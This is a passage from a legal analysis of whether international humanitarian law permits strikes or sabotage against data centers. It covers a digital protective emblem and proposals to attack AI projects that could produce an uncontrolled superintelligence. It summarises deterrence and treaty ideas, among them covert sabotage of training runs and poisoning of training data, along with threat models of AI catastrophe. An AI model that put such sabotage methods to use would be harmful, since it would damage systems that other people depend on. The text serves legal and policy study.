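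The emblem would cover systems used exclusively for medical purposes, the international organizations of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and some activities of their national societies. It would create no new protection. Deleting patient records to disrupt a hospital is already illegal, and a hospital would have the same legal protection with or without the emblem.

SecurityWeek reported that some people worry the emblem would show attackers which systems are "soft targets", or that armed forces would misuse it to protect their own operations. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC answers the first concern with the example of military ambulances, which he says were attacked less often after they began to display the red cross in 1864. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a hacker can hide his identity more easily than a soldier who fires at an ambulance, and criminals looking for ransom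 may not care about the emblem.

A digital emblem would give much less protection against drones. Even if a hospital could mark the records it keeps on rented servers, the mark would not turn the whole commercial data center into a medical unit. It might still affect the legal assessment of an attack, because an attacker that knew the marked records were in the building could not later claim that harm to patients was unforeseeable. But a digital mark does not necessarily reveal where the marked system is.

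The emblem is also years away from general use, because it needs several more years of testing and engineers still have to agree on technical standards. A report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is due in January 2028. States would then have to add the emblem to IHL, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. Saudi Arabia and Microsoft support the ITU's work, and an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, named the emblem an outstanding project in November, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

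A register of civilian-only data centers would address the problem of sites shared by civilian and military users. It could be modeled on a 1999 protocol on cultural property, which lets a state seek enhanced protection for an especially important building if it declares that it will not use the building for military purposes. The register could list data centers that hospitals, water systems and payment systems depend on, provided that no armed forces use them.

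Compliance would be much harder to check at a data center than at a museum. An inspector can see whether soldiers have moved into a museum, but an army could load its software onto a registered data center's servers from hundreds of kilometers away. The company would have to give inspectors reliable records of what its servers do, which many customers would resist. Even then, a warring state might not trust the inspectors.

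The rules of the register should also state that an unlisted data center keeps its ordinary protection, because many companies would not apply and some governments would be slow to nominate sites.

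## Could a strike to stop a dangerous AI project satisfy these rules?

In the wars of 2026, attackers have justified strikes on data centers by saying that the centers were helping their enemy or that they were responding to earlier strikes. Some writers on AI risk consider a different reason for using force, which is to stop a project before it produces a system that could kill or dominate everyone. They worry mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

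### Three proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal for such a strike in a 2023 article in TIME magazine. He called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that if a country that had not agreed to the halt was building a large cluster of chips, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. In the passage on airstrikes, he does not discuss the people inside or near the building.

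*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, mainly predicts how rival states will behave. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarize its argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent threat to their survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". States could covertly spoil a training run or physically damage the computers. The paper recommends building large AI data centers in remote areas to keep cities out of danger.

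The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article XII would allow members to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, they are a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacking state must publicly explain what it is targeting and why, and stop once the threat is gone. Article XII also covers states that never joined the treaty or have left it.

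MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says Article XII obliges members to minimize collateral harm. The draft itself is weaker, since members must minimize harm to civilians and essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". IHL's requirement of feasible precautions also makes some allowance for military needs, but IHL forbids excessive civilian harm even if the mission cannot succeed without it.

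The draft also requires Protective Actions to be "necessary and proportionate", but this test compares the action with the AI activity it is meant to prevent, while the IHL rule compares civilian harm with military advantage. Article XII also does not require the target to be a military objective. Armies would still be bound by IHL, so a commander who relied on the draft alone could order an unlawful strike.

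The targets might be small. The draft would require states to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university lab. An illegal cluster could therefore be in a university building with students nearby.

After each action, an Executive Council would review whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act by unanimous consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. An earlier version, published as *Article XII* on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report to a conference of all the members, but the later draft omits this.

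### A good cause, a treaty or a UN mandate

All three proposals mainly concern whether states should use or threaten force. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, considers it key to think of the agreement as a "defensive military coalition." But a coalition fighting to save humanity would have the same duties under IHL as the state it attacked, and that state could lawfully strike the coalition's military data centers once the fighting began.

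A breach of the treaty would not change what the coalition may attack. If a government breaks its promise not to train large AI models, the engineers and neighbors keep their protection because they did not make that promise. States outside the treaty have not agreed to Article XII, and even member states could not use it to reduce civilians' protection under IHL. The Geneva Conventions forbid special agreements that reduce the rights of the people the Conventions protect, and the same principle should apply to targeting.

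A Security Council mandate would make it legal to use force, but it would not normally change which targets are lawful. In 1999 the UN secretary-general instructed forces under UN command to follow the main IHL rules on targeting, including the ban on attacking civilian objects.

A government might argue that the Security Council can override those rules, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. This argument would be hard to win. The usual authorization of "all necessary measures" contains no instruction to violate IHL, and states can carry it out without doing so. Article 103 also covers only conflicts with other international agreements, and the main targeting rules exist in customary law as well as in treaties.

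The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons did not create a right to bomb civilian buildings in an emergency, though supporters of an exception for humanity's survival could cite it. The court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. That uncertainty concerned only nuclear weapons, and the court also said that any use of them must comply with IHL and that states must never attack civilians.

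### When a different body of law applies

The host government's consent could change the legal analysis much more than a UN mandate would. If a government agrees to a foreign strike on a private lab in its country, there is no armed conflict, because the two states are not fighting each other and the lab's engineers are not an organized armed group. The targeting rules of IHL would therefore not apply. Human rights law and the host country's own law would govern the operation instead, although some states, including the United States, dispute how far their human rights obligations apply abroad.

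This would make it easier to close the lab but harder to bomb it. A government can outlaw dangerous AI training and send police to switch off the machines and seize the chips, without having to show that the lab helps anyone's armed forces. But under human rights law, officials may use lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life, and they cannot accept technicians' deaths as incidental harm. Preventing a catastrophe would count as protecting life, but a government that could send police to disconnect the power would struggle to justify an airstrike on a building with people inside.

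If an armed group already fighting the government controlled the lab, a foreign state that joined the fighting on the government's side and with its consent would have to follow the IHL rules for conflicts with armed groups, including distinction and proportionality.

It is less clear whether a state could consent in advance by joining MIRI's treaty. Members would agree not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, which a lawyer could interpret as permission for strikes on their own territory. But a government whose data center is about to be bombed will probably object. If its objection withdraws its consent, the strike starts an armed conflict and IHL applies.

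Covert sabotage in peacetime may also fall outside IHL. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* examines methods such as poisoning a rival's AI training data. It concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations probably fall below the threshold of a use of force, though other legal limits on how states treat each other still apply.

### Three invented sites

Suppose a state has strong evidence that a neighboring country will produce a superintelligence within months. The two states are at peace, and the neighbor does not consent to an attack. A bombing raid would start an armed conflict, so IHL would apply from the first bomb. The table covers three possible targets.

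| Site | Effective contribution to military action? | Definite military advantage? | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab training a frontier model, with no military users | No | Doubtful, and not enough without a contribution | No |
| Private lab that also runs targeting software for the neighbor's army | Yes, through the army's software | Only if losing that software would affect the fighting | Possibly |
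| Defense ministry site training an AI to carry out cyberattacks | Yes | Usually, if the strike would really delay the weapon | Probably |

The private lab training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may be the most dangerous building in the world, but it does not contribute to military action. In the July primer for Just Security, Schmitt describes military action as the war-fighting and war-supporting activity of the enemy's forces. A company that might cause a disaster by accident does nothing for those forces.

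Alcala and Nasu's approach comes closest to allowing a strike on this lab. In their article for the Lieber Institute, they also suggest that a satellite built to remove debris or repair other satellites could damage them too, so it might qualify as a military objective before anyone uses it that way. One could similarly argue that a model built to write software might qualify because an army could use it to attack power grids. However, Alcala and Nasu still require a contribution to an adversary's military action, and an accident that threatens every country equally is not one.

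The result would change if the attacker learned that the neighbor's government had decided to take over the finished model and use it for military operations. The lab would then have an intended military use, much like a factory with an order for shells.

The second lab can be a military objective because of the army's targeting software. Training the frontier model does not add to the legal case. If the software makes the lab a lawful target, the attacker may destroy it even if the attacker's real aim is to stop the training, because motive does not affect a target's status.

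But if the army's servers are in one building and the training cluster is in another, only the army's building is a lawful target, so the attacker would have to spare the training cluster it wanted to destroy. It may also be hard to show that destroying the targeting software gives the attacker a definite military advantage, because the two countries were at peace until the raid. If the attacker plans one raid and no further fighting, the software may matter very little. The advantage is clearer if the attacker expects the neighbor to respond with artillery or missiles that depend on the software.

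The defense ministry's site is the easiest case. It is developing a weapon for the armed forces, so the attacker can show that the site contributes to military action without the argument about catastrophe. Most of the military precedents in MIRI's draft involve sites of this kind, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which was partly meant to reduce Iraq's ability to produce weapons of mass destruction. These examples show that states have used force against weapons programs, but not that every target was lawful, and they give little support for bombing a private company.

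The military advantage of striking the ministry's site would still have to be definite. If the program is at an early stage and may never produce anything useful, the advantage is speculative. If the program is a few weeks from giving the army a working cyberweapon, and the country has no other suitable computers, the advantage is much clearer. Resilience would reduce the advantage, because one strike would achieve little if the country could resume the training elsewhere within days. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI industry more resilient.

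An attacker would also have to know whether a site was a civilian lab or a weapons program, and the two can use the same chips, power supply and cooling. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as supporters of deterrence assume. MIRI's draft requires credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence. Under IHL, the attacker would instead need good evidence that the site is serving the enemy's armed forces or soon will.

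### Is preventing a catastrophe a military advantage?

The argument that a dangerous AI project is a military target starts with the military power of superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 article by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, warns that AI might automate AI research, which would give the first nation to possess such a system a growing lead in offensive and defensive power. Destroying an enemy's weapon before it is ready offers an obvious military advantage, and superintelligence could be the most powerful weapon ever built.

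A system that nobody controlled might be even worse. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the danger from a single superintelligence to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Suppose a neighbor's nuclear missiles were about to launch because of a computer fault. A state that destroyed them would protect its own soldiers and cities, and hardly anyone would object that the neighbor had not meant to fire. IHL also exists largely to protect civilians, so it seems perverse to interpret it as protecting one empty building even if everyone dies as a result.

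But missiles, unlike a company's computers, are military objectives by nature, whether or not anyone intends to launch them. A closer comparison is a civilian laboratory whose careless work on a virus could start a pandemic. Neighboring countries would have an urgent security interest in closing it, and bombing it might save many lives. Even if preventing the pandemic counted as a military advantage, the laboratory would meet only one of the two conditions, because it would contribute nothing to military action.

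The advantage would also be hard to call definite, because the attacker cannot show that this particular training run would produce the system it fears. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that the field lacks reliable methods for predicting when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They see this uncertainty as a reason to stop early, which may be wise as AI policy, but it weakens the case for a strike under the test for a military objective.

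Every state could use a broader definition of military advantage. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the United States and China would each regard the other's most advanced AI projects as possible threats to its survival. If that made a private lab a lawful target, both countries' leading AI companies could be lawful targets from the first day of a war between them, even if those companies had refused all military work.

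For these reasons, preventing an accidental catastrophe is better described as a security aim than as a military advantage. It matters far more than pressuring an enemy government or cutting its revenue, but like those aims, it is detached from what the enemy's forces are doing. An attacker therefore has a better legal case for striking a project whose superintelligence would obey an enemy army than one whose superintelligence would kill everyone by accident. States that wanted the power to bomb private AI labs would have to change the targeting rules, which MIRI's Article XII doesn't try to do.

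### Weighing a catastrophe against civilian harm

The proportionality rule applies only if the site is a military objective, so it cannot make a strike on the private lab lawful. For the other two sites, the attacker has to decide how much of the benefit of preventing the feared catastrophe it may count as military advantage.

If the target is the ministry's cyberweapon, the attacker can count the harm that the weapon would do in the enemy's hands. Disabling a missile is worth more if the missile carries a nuclear warhead, and the same should be true of software. If the target is the mixed lab, the attacker can count the army's loss of its targeting software. It can't count the end of the frontier training as a military gain unless the army was going to use the model.

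If an attacker counted the whole catastrophe anyway, almost any attack would look proportionate, including one that destroyed a city. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, which would mean 800 million expected deaths in a population of about 8 billion. Even a strike with only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would save 8,000 lives on average, and an attacker could claim that this justified killing thousands of people. No commander could check such an estimate, and the rule would no longer restrain anyone who believed in a large enough disaster.

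The proportionality rule counts only "concrete and direct" military advantage, so an attacker cannot treat saving humanity as the advantage of the strike. The strike would save humanity only if the project would otherwise have succeeded, its developers would have lost control of the system, the system would have caused a catastrophe, and nobody else could build a similar one soon afterwards. Each of these is possible, but together they make that outcome too uncertain to be a direct result of destroying one building.

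MIRI's own estimates make the last step especially doubtful. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A strike on one leading lab would therefore probably delay AI development by months, unless its competitors stopped too.

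An attacker could try to solve this by striking every advanced AI project at once. It would then have to judge each site separately and accept far more civilian harm. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine "Superintelligence Strategy" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organization RAND. One of the three argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. If that is right, a campaign broad enough to stop a superpower's AI development would almost certainly cause excessive civilian harm.

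Someone could accept all this and still think that a state should break the law if the alternative is human extinction. That moral argument does not make the strike lawful, and it depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

### Remote sites, single users and warnings

The private lab is a civilian object, so striking it would be unlawful even if it stood in a desert 100 kilometers from the nearest town and had no outside customers, such as hospitals or banks, that would lose their records. The strike would still be unlawful if the attacker gave two hours' warning, confirmed that everyone had left and destroyed the building without hurting anyone. These facts would matter only in deciding how serious the violation was.

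Expected deaths among the staff, including civilian scientists, matter much more at the ministry's site. It is in the desert, with no neighbors to harm, so these deaths are the main harm the attacker has to count. MIRI's Article XII lists hardware, facilities and other assets as targets and does not mention attacking researchers.

A data center with a single user is also easier to verify as a military target, and the harm from striking it is easier to estimate because the attacker does not have to guess how many clinics would lose their files. A lab that does both civilian and military work can be almost as simple a case if it only trains the company's own models and runs the army's software.

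An evacuation warning could save nearly all the staff, but it would also give the engineers time to copy the unfinished model. As with an army's software, the copy is useful only if suitable chips are available elsewhere. If they are not, the engineers cannot continue training the model, so the attacker usually has little reason to withhold a short warning.

Building AI data centers in remote areas, as advised, therefore protects a country's cities but makes its military AI sites easier to attack lawfully.
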